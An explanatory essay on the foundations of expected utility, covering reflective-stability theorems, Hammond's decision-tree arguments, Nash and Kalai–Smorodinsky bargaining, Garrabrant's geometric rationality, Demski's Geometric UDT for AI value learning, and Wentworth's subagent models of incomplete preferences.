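Suppose a head teacher choosing a school trip always takes the first option listed. The head chooses the museum in situation 1, where the museum is listed before the zoo, and the zoo in situation 2, where the order is reversed.

Two candidates have applied to be the next head, and the post describes two possible successions. In the first succession, the new head is equally likely to face situation 1 or situation 2. The first candidate would choose exactly as the old head does, and the second would always choose the museum. In the second succession, the new head is equally likely to face situation 1 or a situation where every option leads to the museum. The first candidate would choose the zoo in situation 1, and the second would choose the museum, as the old head does.

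| What the new head may face | First candidate leads to | Second candidate leads to | Who matches the old head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation 1 or situation 2 | Even chance of museum or zoo | Museum | First |
| Situation 1 or museum only | Even chance of museum or zoo | Museum | Second |

The old head sees the same two lotteries in the same order both times. By the first axiom, the head must respond the same way both times. But reflective stability requires an even chance in one case and a certain museum trip in the other, so the head can't satisfy both axioms.

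The general proof has the same structure. A direction is *free* at the leader's chosen lottery if the leader could have moved some distance in that direction and still been at an available lottery. Let L₁ and L₂ be the lotteries the leader chooses in situations 1 and 2. Suppose that, for some change d in the probabilities, L₁ + d is also available in situation 1 and L₂ − d is also available in situation 2.

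1. Let the successor face situation 1 or 2 with equal probability. The first candidate matches the leader and gives ½(L₁ + L₂). The second chooses L₁ and L₂ − d, which gives ½(L₁ + L₂ − d). A stable leader must get the first result.
2. Replace situation 2 with one in which every option leads to L₂ − d. The first candidate now chooses L₁ + d in situation 1, which gives ½(L₁ + d + L₂ − d), or ½(L₁ + L₂). The second matches the leader and gives ½(L₁ + L₂ − d). A stable leader must now get the second result.

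The leader faces the same list in both cases, so this is a contradiction. So no direction can be free in one situation if its opposite is free in another. If the available moves have different lengths, we can shorten the longer one by mixing it with the leader's choice.

We can also use the same situation twice. If the head tosses a coin between the museum and the zoo, the head could have made either one more likely, so shifts in two opposite directions were available. The theorem therefore rules out choosing any mixture strictly between two different lotteries. This goes further than the argument from Pareto improvements, which allowed Ana and Ben to split one day of their weekend.

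### One direction for every situation

Let D be the set of all changes the leader could have made but didn't, across every situation. If d₁ was available in one situation and d₂ in another, we can construct a choice of successor that makes any mixture of d₁ and d₂ available. The leader faces the first situation with probability p and the second with probability 1 − p. One candidate would act as the leader does, and the other would make both changes. Appointing the second candidate changes the overall lottery by pd₁ + (1 − p)d₂. This can't be zero, because d₁ and d₂ would then point in opposite directions. D is therefore convex.

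Reversing every change in D gives another convex set that shares no member with D. By the separating hyperplane theorem, a flat surface lies between the two sets, and it passes through zero because both contain arbitrarily small changes. Let u be the direction perpendicular to this surface, pointing away from D. No available change moves the leader further in direction u, so the leader's choice is already as far as possible in that direction in every situation.

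This direction gives the agent's utilities. Its components u₁, …, uₙ assign a number to each outcome, and the distance of a lottery L along u is

u₁L₁ + … + uₙLₙ,

where Lᵢ is now the probability of outcome i. That sum is the lottery's expected utility.

The leader can't have two such directions. Suppose two different directions u and v, each scaled to length 1, both worked. Take a lottery that gives every outcome some probability, and make two options by shifting it slightly, one by u − v and the other by v − u. The first option is further along u and the second is further along v, so the two directions require different choices from the same list.

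Some lotteries are equally far along u. Suppose the outcomes are the museum, the zoo and a cancelled trip, with utilities in the proportions 1, 0 and −1. A certain trip to the zoo has an expected utility of 0, and so does an even chance of the museum or a cancelled trip. The leader can't toss a coin to break the tie, so the post applies the separating hyperplane theorem again to the changes that lie in the first surface. If the resulting second direction gave the outcomes −1, 2 and −1, the leader would choose the zoo, whereas the opposite direction would lead to the gamble.

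With n outcomes, repeating this gives n − 1 directions, each of which matters only when all the earlier ones tie. Mathematicians call such an order *lexicographic*, like the order of words in a dictionary. The post uses the term "expected-utility maximiser" more broadly than usual, to include an agent that chooses this way.

The converse is easier to prove. A successor who matches this leader has the highest expected utility in every situation, so no rival can have a higher average across situations. If a rival ties on the first direction, the same argument applies to the second, and so on. These agents are therefore reflectively stable.

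### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem gives one direction for all situations without using Pareto improvements, but it also allows directions that nobody would want. For example, a head teacher who always makes the trip as bad as possible for the children is reflectively stable. To get nonnegative weights on Ana's and Ben's scores, we would have to assume that the agent respects their unanimous preferences and then use a result like Harsanyi's.

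The first axiom is essential. In the school example, the head fails because they can't tell from the list of lotteries which candidate is a match. If the head could also look at the candidates, a simple rule would work, which is to take the first trip on the list but appoint a candidate who does the same. That rule is stable even though it doesn't maximise expected utility. An agent with a reason to consider how it reached a choice, or who is offering it, can reject the axiom without being unstable.

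It is also unclear what an unstable leader loses. The post argues that an organisation won't keep behaving the same way if its leaders choose successors unlike themselves. This may explain why we should expect to find stable agents, but it doesn't show that a leader who appoints someone with better judgement has made a mistake.

The theorem doesn't cover counterfactual mugging either. In the succession set-up, the lotteries in one situation can't depend on what the successor would do in another, but Omega's payment after heads depends on what the successor would do after tails. Suppose a leader who maximises expected dollars would refuse Omega after tails but must appoint a successor before the toss. A successor who pays is worth $4,950 on average, so the leader appoints one, even if a successor who refuses is available. This expected-utility maximiser therefore doesn't choose a successor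 like itself. An updateless agent does, but the theorem can't be the reason to prefer that agent.

The proof requires every combination of lotteries to be possible, and a commenter questioned whether this makes sense for things people care about. The commenter's first example was an agent that climbs a mountain for the sake of climbing. If outcomes include the action, as in the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's theory, the agent satisfies the consequentialism axiom, but trivially. If outcomes are only what the action causes, the agent violates the axiom, because it wants to climb regardless of what happens afterwards.

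The post's author replied that an outcome is just a member of a finite set, and that we must divide up the possible histories of the world so that any action could lead to any outcome. If "climb" is an action, there must then be a situation in which climbing is certain to lead to "I don't climb, and it is sunny", which the commenter pointed out is impossible. The author preferred to treat actions as something like signals to the muscles, with reaching the top as an outcome. The commenter replied that a dancer may simply want to move their legs. The author had already accepted that counting actions as part of the outcomes breaks the theorem, and that theorems about behaviour alone can't fully describe human values.

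This seems to be a serious limit. Suppose a parent has one ticket and two children, and prefers tossing a coin to giving the ticket to either child directly. If the outcomes are only who gets the ticket, the parent chooses a mixture of the two options and so can't be stable. We could instead count "gets the ticket after a fair toss" as a separate outcome. But the theorem would then need a situation in which the parent hands over the ticket without a toss and the child still "gets the ticket after a fair toss".

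The blog post *Is there a dynamic argument for expected utility maximisation?* raises the same problem for arguments from sequences of choices generally. If an outcome includes everything the agent cares about, it may include facts about earlier choices, and then the same outcome can't appear at several points in a sequence. The post suggests testing decision rules on an agent that cares only about money, since the necessary lotteries exist for that agent. If expected utility is the right rule for that agent, it may be the simplest rule that could be right for everyone. The post offers this as an idea for others to develop, and the last step relies on an appeal to simplicity, not a proof.

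The restriction to finitely many outcomes matters less in everyday cases. The 2026 post needs it because its version of the separating hyperplane theorem works only in finitely many dimensions.

### Hammond's decision trees

The economist Peter Hammond reached a similar conclusion much earlier, in *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility* (1988). He used decision trees, diagrams that branch wherever the agent makes a choice or something uncertain happens. The paper opens with the "almost unquestioned hypothesis" that we should value acts by their consequences (quoted in Levi 2012, *Consequentialism and sequential choice*).

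Grilo (2026) posted a plain-language account of the argument in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*. The AI model Claude Opus 5 wrote the account, and Grilo reports that Hammond called it a very good summary. It gives three main premises. If two decision trees make the same consequences available, acceptable behaviour must lead to the same consequences in both. The agent must treat the remaining part of a tree as it would if that part were the whole tree. The agent's rule must also apply to every finite tree.

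To see how these premises constrain an agent, suppose you prefer a certain £3,000 to an 80 per cent chance of £4,000, but prefer a 20 per cent chance of £4,000 to a 25 per cent chance of £3,000. Many people have preferences like these. The example is a version of a puzzle devised by the economist Maurice Allais.

Now consider a tree that ends with nothing three times in four and otherwise offers you the first choice. Planning to take the £3,000 gives you a 25 per cent chance of getting it. Planning to gamble gives you a 20 per cent chance of £4,000, so by your second preference you should plan to gamble. But if you reach the choice, the remaining tree is the same as the first choice on its own, so you should take the £3,000. Hammond's premises don't allow both. They require your preferences to satisfy the independence axiom, and your preferences here violate it.

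A resolute agent would gamble at that point because it had planned to, even though it would take the £3,000 if offered the same choice without an earlier plan. It gets the lottery it wanted at the start, so it loses nothing by the preferences it had then. To criticise it, Hammond needs the premise that earlier parts of the decision tree don't matter to later choices, which resolute choosers deny.

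From the three premises, Hammond derives a complete and transitive ranking of lotteries that satisfies independence. If continuity is added, so that a tiny change in probability can't make an acceptable option unacceptable, the ranking follows expected utility. Subjective probabilities also follow if, in addition, the state of the world matters only when it affects what the agent receives, the same consequences are available in every state, and the agent ranks at least three of them differently.

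A commenter on Grilo's post pointed out that the completeness here describes behaviour. Under Hammond's rule, at least one option is always acceptable, and several may be. The rule would therefore give the same description of someone who finds two jobs equally good and someone who can't compare them and picks one arbitrarily.

### Avoiding regret

Hammond (2022) revises the argument to centre on regret in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*. He borrows Savage's example of a man who is buying a car for $2,134.56 and is tempted to add a radio, bringing the total to $2,228.41. The difference seems trifling. But the man then realises that he wouldn't pay $93.85 for a radio if he already owned the car, so ordering it would be a mistake. Hammond uses "regret" to mean regret about a mistake that should have been obvious beforehand, not disappointment when a good gamble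 loses.

For every pair of consequence lotteries, the agent first judges which of them, if either, would be regrettable. Hammond calls a full set of these judgements *prerational* if there is a way of behaving that, in every finite decision tree and every remaining part of a tree, leads to exactly the consequences that aren't regrettable. He proves that the judgements are prerational if and only if they are complete and transitive, and satisfy independence and a strict form of the *sure-thing principle*. Under that principle, if two options differ only when some event happens, the agent should rank them as it would if it knew the event had happened.

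The new version no longer assumes that agents carry out their plans. Hammond (2025), in *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees*, explains that a plan doesn't determine what an agent does later. Only the choice the agent actually makes when it reaches a decision counts, so its actual behaviour can't be inconsistent with itself. He therefore describes dynamic consistency as "satisfied by construction".

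This removes one premise, but it doesn't answer the resolute chooser. Hammond defines an agent's behaviour at each point as depending only on the part of the decision tree that remains. Someone who takes £3,000 when it is offered afresh, but gambles when facing the same choice because of an earlier plan, doesn't fit that definition. The disagreement is now about how to describe an agent's behaviour rather than about a premise concerning consistency.

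Like the 2026 theorem, Hammond's allows lexicographic rankings unless we add continuity. In his example with three consequences, the agent first minimises the chance of the worst, then maximises the chance of the best. A patient with this ranking would accept a much smaller chance of full recovery to reduce the risk of death, however slightly. Under Hammond's conditions, a head teacher who thinks the museum and the zoo equally good can toss a coin, because both trips are acceptable, whereas the 2026 theorem requires the head to have a tie-breaker.

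Hammond also requires every chance branch to have a positive probability. The agent's choice on a branch with zero probability would not affect the consequences of the whole tree, so every option there would be acceptable. Since the agent must treat the same choice the same way wherever it occurs, every option would then be acceptable everywhere. In *Consequentialism, Non-Archimedean Probabilities, and Lexicographic Expected Utility*, Hammond handles such events by allowing infinitesimal probabilities, and gets a form of lexicographic expected utility.

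In his 2025 paper, Hammond considers agents who can't draw the whole decision tree in advance. Earlier writers had used Odysseus and the Sirens as an example of changing tastes, since he commits himself before he hears the song. For Hammond, Circe adds branches to Odysseus's tree when she explains the danger and how to survive it. In the 2022 paper, he says it is important to let an agent depart from its original plan when its tree can grow unpredictably. If someone first hears of Omega when it asks for the $100, their tree has just grown in this way, and they have no earlier plan to keep.

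## Bargaining rules that set new weights in each situation

Ana and Ben missed a plan that was better for both of them when they split each day of their weekend in half. But the best-known rules for fair bargaining recommend those splits to people who bargain over one day at a time, and there are serious arguments for these rules.

### Nash's solution

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, asked what two people should each expect to gain from working together if they bargain equally well and know each other's tastes. He assumed that they maximise expected utility and can mix agreements by lottery, which makes the set of achievable utility pairs convex. He set both people's utilities to 0 at the *disagreement point*, the outcome if they fail to agree.

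He required three things of a solution:

- No available agreement is better for both people.
- Removing other agreements from the set doesn't change the solution.
- If the set of achievable scores is symmetrical, both people gain the same amount.

The solution also can't depend on the units of either person's utility. Only one rule meets all these conditions. Among the agreements that leave neither person worse off than they would be without an agreement, it picks the one with the largest product of the two people's gains.

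To prove this, Nash rescales both people's utilities so that the point with the largest product becomes (1, 1). No achievable point can then have gains that sum to more than 2, because moving a little way from (1, 1) towards such a point would give a product above 1. We can therefore enclose the achievable set in a large symmetrical square with one side on the line where the gains sum to 2. In the square, (1, 1) is the only point that treats both people alike and leaves no way to make both better off, so it is the solution there. Removing the points outside the achievable set doesn't change the solution, so (1, 1) is also the solution to the original problem.

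After the rescaling in the proof, the solution has the largest unweighted sum of gains. In the original units, that is the sum of each person's gain divided by their gain at the solution. If the gains at the solution are g₁ and g₂, the supporting weights are therefore 1/g₁ and 1/g₂, so the person who gains less gets more weight.

Nash's own example is a barter between Bill, who owns a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box, and Jack, who owns a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat. In the solution, Bill trades the book, whip, ball and bat for the pen, toy and knife. By Nash's figures, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, so the weights on Bill's and Jack's gains are in the ratio 5 to 12. Each of the nine things goes to whoever values it more after weighting. The ball, for example, is worth 2 to Bill and 1 to Jack, but it goes to Jack because 12 × 1 is more than 5 × 2.

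Now suppose Jack never had the pen, which was worth 10 to Bill and 1 to Jack. The largest product is then 4.5 × 4.5, which they reach if Bill gives up the book, the whip and a three-quarters chance of the bat in return for the toy and the knife. Their weights are now equal, so Bill keeps the ball. Each still values the ball as he did before, and only the rest of the deal is different.

### Bargaining by the day and by the weekend

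Suppose Ana and Ben stay at home and score 0 if they can't agree. If they spend a fraction a of Saturday walking, Ana gains 4a and Ben gains 1 − a. The product of their gains is largest when a is one half, which gives Ana 2 and Ben 0.5, with weights of 1 for Ana and 4 for Ben. On Sunday the rule gives an even split again, with the weights reversed. Each friend gets a total of 2.5 over the weekend.

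If the friends apply the rule once to the whole weekend, it picks the walk and the concert. Each friend gets 4, so the product is 16, compared with 6.25 for the two splits, and the weights are equal. The same rule gives a better result when they apply it to everything at once.

Other bargaining rules behave similarly. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) showed in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* that a different set of four axioms also leaves exactly one solution for two people. Their rule gives both people the same fraction of the most each could have gained. On Saturday, Ana could have gained 4 and Ben 1, so Ana gains 2 and Ben gains 0.5. On Sunday they again split the day evenly. Over the whole weekend, each could have gained 5, and the rule gives each of them 4.

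The two rules can give different results. If Ana and Ben share a cake but Ben is full after half of it, Nash's rule gives them half each. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule gives Ana two thirds, because she could have enjoyed the whole cake while Ben could have enjoyed only half.

Bargaining early prevents a group from missing Pareto improvements, but it doesn't always leave everyone better off than bargaining late. Suppose there is an even chance that Ana and Ben will have 4 points to divide. Otherwise, the only activity available to them will be worth 2 points to Ana and nothing to Ben. If they wait, Nash's rule divides the 4 points equally, so Ana expects 2 points overall and Ben expects 1. If they bargain beforehand, the rule gives Ana only 1 of the 4 points, because she may get the 2 points anyway. Each of them then expects 1.5 points, so Ana would rather wait.

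Under the conditions of Myerson's second theorem, utilitarian and egalitarian rules are the only ones for which planning early never lowers anyone's expected welfare. Nash's rule satisfies the theorem's other conditions but is neither, so there must be some example like this one. Ana and Ben might therefore agree on Nash's rule and still disagree about when to use it.

### Units and walking away

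An advantage of Nash's rule is that its outcome does not depend on the units each person uses to score the options. With equal fixed weights, Ben could turn a Saturday of walking into a Saturday of film just by scoring the film at 5 instead of 1. Nash's rule splits the day the same way in both cases because its weights adjust from 1:4 to 5:4. Using fixed weights requires first deciding how Ana's points compare with Ben's.

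In place of that comparison, Nash's rule needs a disagreement point, which can give a lot of power to someone who doesn't much care whether there is a deal. A commenter under *A fungibility theorem* described two people pooling their money for a lottery ticket. Compared with buying no ticket, the first person gains 0.025 from a ticket that might win a koala and 0.005 from one that might win a lemur. The second gains 0.24 from the koala ticket and 0.86 from the lemur ticket. If these are the only choices, Nash's rule selects the koala ticket because the product of their gains is larger, although the second person would much prefer the lemur ticket. The nearly indifferent person's gains get almost ten times as much weight per point as the other's.

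That advantage disappears if a ticket for an ibis then goes on sale and the nearly indifferent person badly wants an ibis. The commenter doubted that we would want our ethics to work this way when the disagreement point is something like everybody dying, because whoever minded that outcome least would have the most influence.

### Diamond's objection to fixed weights

Peter Diamond criticised fixed weights on grounds of fairness in 1967. *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions* (Epstein and Segal, 1992) describes his example. A government has one indivisible good and two identical citizens, A and B. It can give the good to A or toss a coin for it. With equal weights, both policies have an expected total utility of 1, so a government that follows Harsanyi's theorem is indifferent between them. Many people think the coin toss is better because it gives both citizens a fair chance.

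Epstein and Segal keep Harsanyi's assumptions about individuals and a strong Pareto condition, but they replace the independence axiom for society with two conditions on pairs of options that society ranks equally. First, society must be indifferent between a lottery that gives one option a probability of one third and the other two thirds, and a lottery with those probabilities swapped. Second, if some people prefer one option and some prefer the other, society must prefer an even lottery between them to either option.

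They prove that social welfare must then be a quadratic function of people's expected utilities that rises with each person's utility and favours balance between them. One such function is u_A + u_B + u_A·u_B, which is 1.25 for the coin toss and 1 for giving the good to A. It equals (1 + u_A)(1 + u_B) − 1, so a government maximising it makes the same choices as Nash's rule would if having no agreement were worth −1 to each citizen.

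According to Epstein and Segal, Harsanyi argued in 1975 that giving artificial randomisation a moral role leads to very counterintuitive policies. They call his arguments cogent but still defend a preference for randomising.

Diamond's example doesn't by itself require weights to change. Equal weights allow the coin toss, since all the policies tie, but they give no reason to prefer it. Tossing a fair coin for each good can require different weights if the citizens value the goods slightly differently. Suppose one good is worth 1 to A and 0.9 to B. A fair toss is optimal only if A's and B's weights are in the ratio 9 to 10. If another good is worth 0.9 to A and 1 to B, the ratio must be 10 to 9. Tossing for both goods gives each citizen an expected 0.95, whereas giving each good to the person who values it more is also fair and gives them 1 each.

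### Geometric rationality

Scott Garrabrant thinks a single agent may have reason to behave like a bargaining group. In what he calls *geometric rationality*, the agent has several utility functions and ranks lotteries by a geometric average of the expected utilities. If there are two equally important utility functions, this is the same as ranking lotteries by the product of the two expected utilities, as in Nash's rule.

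His main example is a married couple choosing where to live. The wife prefers Atlanta and the husband prefers Boston. The husband may also get a job in California, which would suit him much better than either city and his wife about as well as Boston. The numbers here are invented to fit his story.

| City | Wife's score | Husband's score |
|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 3 | 1 |
| Boston | 2 | 4 |
| California | 2 | 10 |

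If the job isn't a possibility, Boston has the higher product, 8 compared with 3. Now suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that the husband gets the job, in which case the couple will go to California. If they plan to move to Atlanta otherwise, the wife expects 2.2 and the husband 8.2, a product of about 18.0. If they plan on Boston instead, she expects 2 and he expects 8.8, a product of 17.6. So they now plan on Atlanta. The husband's preferences count for so much if he gets the job that it seems fair for his wife to get her way if he doesn't.

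This breaks the independence axiom, because mixing both options with the same chance of California reverses the couple's preference. A critic could try to make money from them by waiting until the job falls through and then charging a penny to switch their plan to Boston. Garrabrant replies that the couple wouldn't pay, because they are being updateless and still take into account the worlds where the husband got the job. He thinks they might choose Atlanta even if they had never discussed it before the job fell through, because they would have agreed to it.

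If the couple move from Boston to Atlanta, the wife gains 1 and the husband loses 3, so Atlanta is better only if her weight is at least three times his. The weights implied by the product make hers twice his without the job, and about 3.7 times his with an 80 per cent chance of it. Their whole plan, including the move to California, is optimal under that single weighting. The weighting changes only when the probability of the job changes, so Garrabrant's example resembles Wei Dai's rule that starts again for each prior.

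It also harms the couple less than Ana and Ben's splits harmed them. If the wife's weight is exactly three times her husband's, Atlanta and Boston tie, so both moves are optimal under that weighting. But the tie doesn't account for the couple's strict preference for Boston in one case and Atlanta in the other.

A critic writing under the name Closed Limelike Curves objects to calling any of this rationality. The critic argues that multiplying expected utilities is a rule for making collective decisions, already known by names such as Nash bargaining and proportional fairness. Such a rule can be useful when people lack information or need the right incentives, but it doesn't give the group preferences in the usual sense. In the critic's view, only Harsanyi's weighted sums can do that, and presenting the rule as a new kind of rationality makes people think they have found a rival to expected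 utility.

That seems a fair description of the couple, but it doesn't show that they are making a mistake. Like Ana and Ben, they can reject Harsanyi's premise that a group has expected-utility preferences. The objection matters more when he applies the idea to one person's conflicting desires, because we normally expect one person to have preferences.

*Is “VNM-agent” one of several options* gives a more modest version, which it credits to Garrabrant. Someone who cares a lot about a possible event may spend money preparing for it, and will then have less influence over the economy if it doesn't happen. So what the economy produces if the event doesn't happen depends on whether people thought it might. The post tentatively suggests that economies violate independence in this way and still become better at getting things done.

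### Fixed exponents

Geometric rules, which maximise a weighted product of gains, have the same kind of mathematical support that the complete class theorem gives weighted sums. Suppose a choice from a convex set is Pareto-optimal, its gains g₁, …, gₙ are all positive, and it maximises the weighted sum with weights w₁, …, wₙ. Then it also maximises the product of the gains raised to powers proportional to w₁g₁, …, wₙgₙ.

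On Saturday Ana's weight is 1 and her gain is 2, while Ben's weight is 4 and his gain is 0.5. Multiplying weight by gain gives each of them a power of 2, and both powers are 2 again on Sunday. Friends who split both days change their weights overnight but keep the same powers, so they could say they are consistent. If they walked all Saturday and went to the concert all Sunday, their weights could stay equal, but describing each day by a product of their gains would require giving all the power to Ana on Saturday and all of it to Ben on Sunday.

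So keeping some set of numbers fixed isn't enough to avoid missed improvements. Fixed weights avoid them because a weighted sum has a separate term for each day, which a product of weekend totals doesn't have.

The result of a geometric rule also depends on how we count the interests. Garrabrant imagines someone who gives two thirds of the power to saving the world and one third to playing video games. They might be in any of five kinds of world, numbered 1 to 5, and an hour's work does five times as much good in world 5 as in world 1. If gaming counts as a single interest, the best plan is to play full-time in worlds 1 and 2 and work full-time in the other three.

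But someone who wants to play in world 5 gets nothing from games played in world 1. Garrabrant therefore divides the gaming interest into five, one for each world, and gives each a fifteenth of the power. The desire to save the world stays a single interest, because it covers all the worlds equally. The share of time spent working is then zero in world 1, a half in world 2, two thirds in world 3, three quarters in world 4 and four fifths in world 5.

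### Puppies, rainbows and nosy neighbours

Values that extend to other possible worlds cause problems for updateless agents. In November 2025, Demski proposed a bargaining rule to address this in *Geometric UDT* (UDT stands for updateless decision theory). Demski wondered how a superintelligent AI system that has to find out what humans value could do so if it always follows the policy that looked best under its original prior.

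Suppose humans value either rainbows or puppies, and the system thinks each is equally likely. It will find out which within seconds of being switched on. Filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100 if humans value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. Making the wrong thing is worth nothing. The best policy is to make whatever humans turn out to value, which has an expected score of 95, compared with 50 for always making rainbows. An updateless agent therefore behaves just like one that updates.

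The result changes if the values are what Demski calls *nosy neighbours*, a term he credits to a commenter named Diffractor. Someone with nosy values cares about what happens in worlds where humans value something else. For example, they might care about patterns in the Game of Life, a simple mathematical system, wherever in the mathematics those patterns occur. Demski thinks the problem can arise even if we don't believe that other possible worlds exist, because a detailed simulation of the rainbow world inside the puppy world would be enough.

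He had raised the problem in the comments under *Complete Class* seven years earlier. The commenter cousin_it gave the example of someone who learns from Zeus that cows have feelings and concludes that eating them would have been wrong even if Zeus had said they had none. The commenter thought this reasoning too irrational to be worth modelling. Diffractor disagreed, and suggested that someone looking at a mathematical universe whose inhabitants had decided torture was good might reasonably hope for a cosmic ray to reverse an agent's goals there.

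Suppose both possible values count each world equally. The scores are then as follows.

| Policy | Score if humans value rainbows | Score if humans value puppies | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always make rainbows | 200 | 0 | 100 |
| Always make puppies | 0 | 180 | 90 |
| Make what humans value | 100 | 90 | 95 |
| Make what they don't value | 100 | 90 | 95 |

With even odds, the updateless agent always makes rainbows. Even after it has found overwhelming evidence that humans value puppies, it makes none.

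Making what humans value is still Pareto-optimal, so it must maximise the weighted total for some choice of weights. The only weights that work are 9 for rainbows and 10 for puppies, which correspond to a probability of about 47 per cent that humans value rainbows. But all four policies have the same total under those weights, as does any mixture of them. If the probability is slightly higher, the agent always makes rainbows, and if it is slightly lower, the agent always makes puppies.

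### Bargaining from what an updating agent would do

Demski proposes treating the two possible values as parties to a bargain. The disagreement point is the policy an ordinary updating agent would follow. The system chooses the policy with the largest product of the two values' gains over the disagreement point, so neither value does worse than it would under updating.

In the table, an updating agent would make what humans value, which gives scores of 100 and 90. No other policy raises one of these scores without lowering the other, so bargaining does not change them.

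Bargaining helps when the two worlds have different exchange rates. Suppose the system can make 1 unit of rainbows in the rainbow world but 4 in the puppy world, and 1 unit of puppies in the puppy world but 4 in the rainbow world. An updating agent makes what humans value in each world, so it scores 1 whichever value is right. Making puppies in the rainbow world and rainbows in the puppy world scores 4 whichever value is right. Like Ana and Ben, the updating agent misses a Pareto improvement, which an agent following Demski's rule would take.

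Demski points out that the rule picks a Pareto-optimal policy, so the complete class theorem still gives that policy a supporting prior. He calls this a "fair" prior to distinguish it from the honest prior, which describes what the agent believes. In the table, the honest prior is 1:1 and the fair prior is 9:10.

Demski also mentions a version that adjusts the weight of each hypothesis for its probability, so that the result depends less on how we divide the possibilities into hypotheses. A commenter worried that this would favour unlikely hypotheses when gains are below 1. That isn't a problem if the adjustment raises each gain to the power of its hypothesis's probability, because changing the units then multiplies every policy's product by the same amount and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

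The same commenter pointed out that the product of two losses is positive. Maximising the product could therefore favour a policy that is worse on both values. In the table, a system that made nothing would score 100 less if humans value rainbows and 90 less if they value puppies, and the product of those losses is 9,000. The remedy is to consider only policies that leave neither value worse off, as Nash did.

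Demski's own main concern is hypotheses that are exact opposites. Suppose we add one hypothesis that humans want as much thunder as possible and another that they want as little as possible. Any gain for one is a loss for the other, so a Pareto improvement must leave both with a gain of 0. The product for the improvement that raised two scores from 1 to 4 is then 3 × 3 × 0 × 0 = 0, the same as for no agreement. A single opposed pair can therefore stop the rule from preferring an improvement that affects neither of them.

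If every hypothesis has an exact opposite, there are no Pareto improvements. Demski says this will often happen with machine learning, where the set of hypotheses may be very broad. He suggests requiring Pareto-optimality only for a "winning coalition" of hypotheses that very probably includes what humans value, but he doesn't say how to choose one.

### Whether rainbows are the right answer

One commenter thought the updateless agent was right to make rainbows. If neither value depends on which world we are in, there is no point in finding out, and rainbows take fewer resources to make.

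Demski replied that this would be correct if the even odds described what we want. But if we have true values and don't know what they are, he thinks his rule serves those values better, whatever they turn out to be. Always making rainbows would be an avoidable catastrophe if humans value puppies. He compared his approach to how some statisticians look for guarantees that hold whatever the true value of an unknown quantity is.

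The table doesn't quite support that reply. If humans value rainbows, making what they value scores 100, and always making rainbows scores 200. Demski's rule is at least as good as updating, whichever value is right, but it isn't always better than the policy the commenter prefers. It protects against a score of 0, but someone who wants that protection needs a reason other than Pareto improvements.

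The last two rows of the table also support the commenter. Making what humans don't value gets the same scores as making what they do value, so Demski's rule ranks them equally. Most people would find it absurd to fill the universe with puppies for humans who value rainbows, so they probably don't believe that our values are as nosy as the example requires.

Another commenter suggested changing the system's goal instead. The system could aim to match what it makes to the values it observes around it, without trying to satisfy those values everywhere. That would restore the original version of the problem, where updateless reasoning already gave the right answer. But it would also mean abandoning any part of human values that extends to other worlds, and Demski thinks there may be such a part.

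### Describing a choice and making it

The tie under weights of 9:10 helps us judge an older criticism of the complete class theorem. In a comment on *Complete Class*, jessicata used Nash bargaining to argue that the theorem lets us rationalise any Pareto-optimal choice as maximising a weighted sum, but doesn't show that anyone could have made the choice that way. She thought the same criticism applied to Bayesianism, and Demski largely agreed.

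Wei Dai raised a similar doubt about weights that an agent can calculate only after it has found its choice. If we have to solve the bargaining problem to get the weights, he asked, why build a machine that maximises a weighted sum instead of one that bargains?

For some bargains, the machine with weights may not make the choice the bargain made. With weights of 1 for Ana and 4 for Ben on Saturday, every way of dividing the day ties, so the machine might have them walk all day. If Demski's system maximises expected utility under the fair prior, it might always make rainbows, which the fair prior was meant to prevent. In these cases the weights determine which choices are acceptable but leave out the part of the bargain that selected one of them.

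The commenter cousin_it suggested that merging AI systems could reach any Pareto-optimal point by choosing at random among several successors, each of which maximises a weighted sum, with tie-breakers where necessary. Ana and Ben could toss a coin between a machine that picks the walk and one that picks the film. That works, but they would still need to bargain over the coin's odds.

*Winning isn't enough* (Clifton and DiGiovanni, 2024) argues more broadly that aiming to "win" rules out very little, so we also need principles such as Occam's razor, which favours simple hypotheses. It explains that complete class theorems and similar arguments concern whether someone could model your behaviour as a Bayesian's, and don't show that you should write down probabilities and utilities and calculate the best policy.

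This criticism is right about how people make decisions, but it doesn't justify bargaining afresh each day. Ana and Ben lose 1.5 points each by splitting both days, whether or not they think about weights. People can also sometimes use weights to decide. Any ratio strictly between 1:4 and 4:1 makes the walk and the concert the only best choices, so the friends could agree on equal weights on Friday and use them on both mornings without bargaining again.

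## Agents that act only on unanimous gains

Ana and Ben could also manage without weights or bargaining. They could start with a default plan and make only Pareto improvements to it, meaning changes that help at least one of them and harm neither. They would then never have to decide how to weigh Ana's gain against Ben's loss.

In *Why Subagents?* (2019), Wentworth uses groups like this to describe a single agent with *incomplete* preferences. Such an agent can't rank some pairs of options but isn't indifferent between them. Wentworth's example is an agent that prefers any topping to plain cheese pizza, and prefers pepperoni and mushroom together to either alone. It won't swap pepperoni for mushroom, or mushroom for pepperoni.

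Thornley calls this a *preferential gap*, which differs from indifference. If you are indifferent between two pots of ten dollars, adding a dollar to one makes you prefer it. But if you can't choose between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album, to use Thornley's example, adding a dollar to the egg may not make you prefer the egg. A utility function can't represent preferential gaps, because when two options have the same utility, improving one makes it preferred.

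Wentworth models the pizza agent as a committee in which every member has a veto. One member wants pepperoni and the other wants mushroom, so cheese scores (0, 0), pepperoni (1, 0), mushroom (0, 1) and both toppings (1, 1). The committee accepts a swap only if it is a Pareto improvement. With finitely many options, a committee can represent any preferences that contain no cycles. To construct the committee, we place the options in a space with enough dimensions that one option is higher than another in every dimension exactly when the agent prefers it. Each dimension gives one member's scores.

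The topping the committee ends up with depends on the order of the offers. If it starts with cheese, it accepts whichever of mushroom or pepperoni is offered first and then refuses the other. Wentworth thinks financial markets work like this. Past trades determine which traders are rich, and the rich ones won't hand their wealth back, so two markets with the same prices today can behave differently later.

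Such a committee wastes nothing in any single swap, since it never accepts one that makes a member worse off, but its policy as a whole does waste something. In 2019 Wentworth thought the committee wasted nothing.

### Two offers

Suppose the committee will get one of two offers with equal probability. One changes the members' scores by (−1, +3) and the other by (+3, −1). Each offer harms one member, who vetoes it, so the committee always stays at (0, 0).

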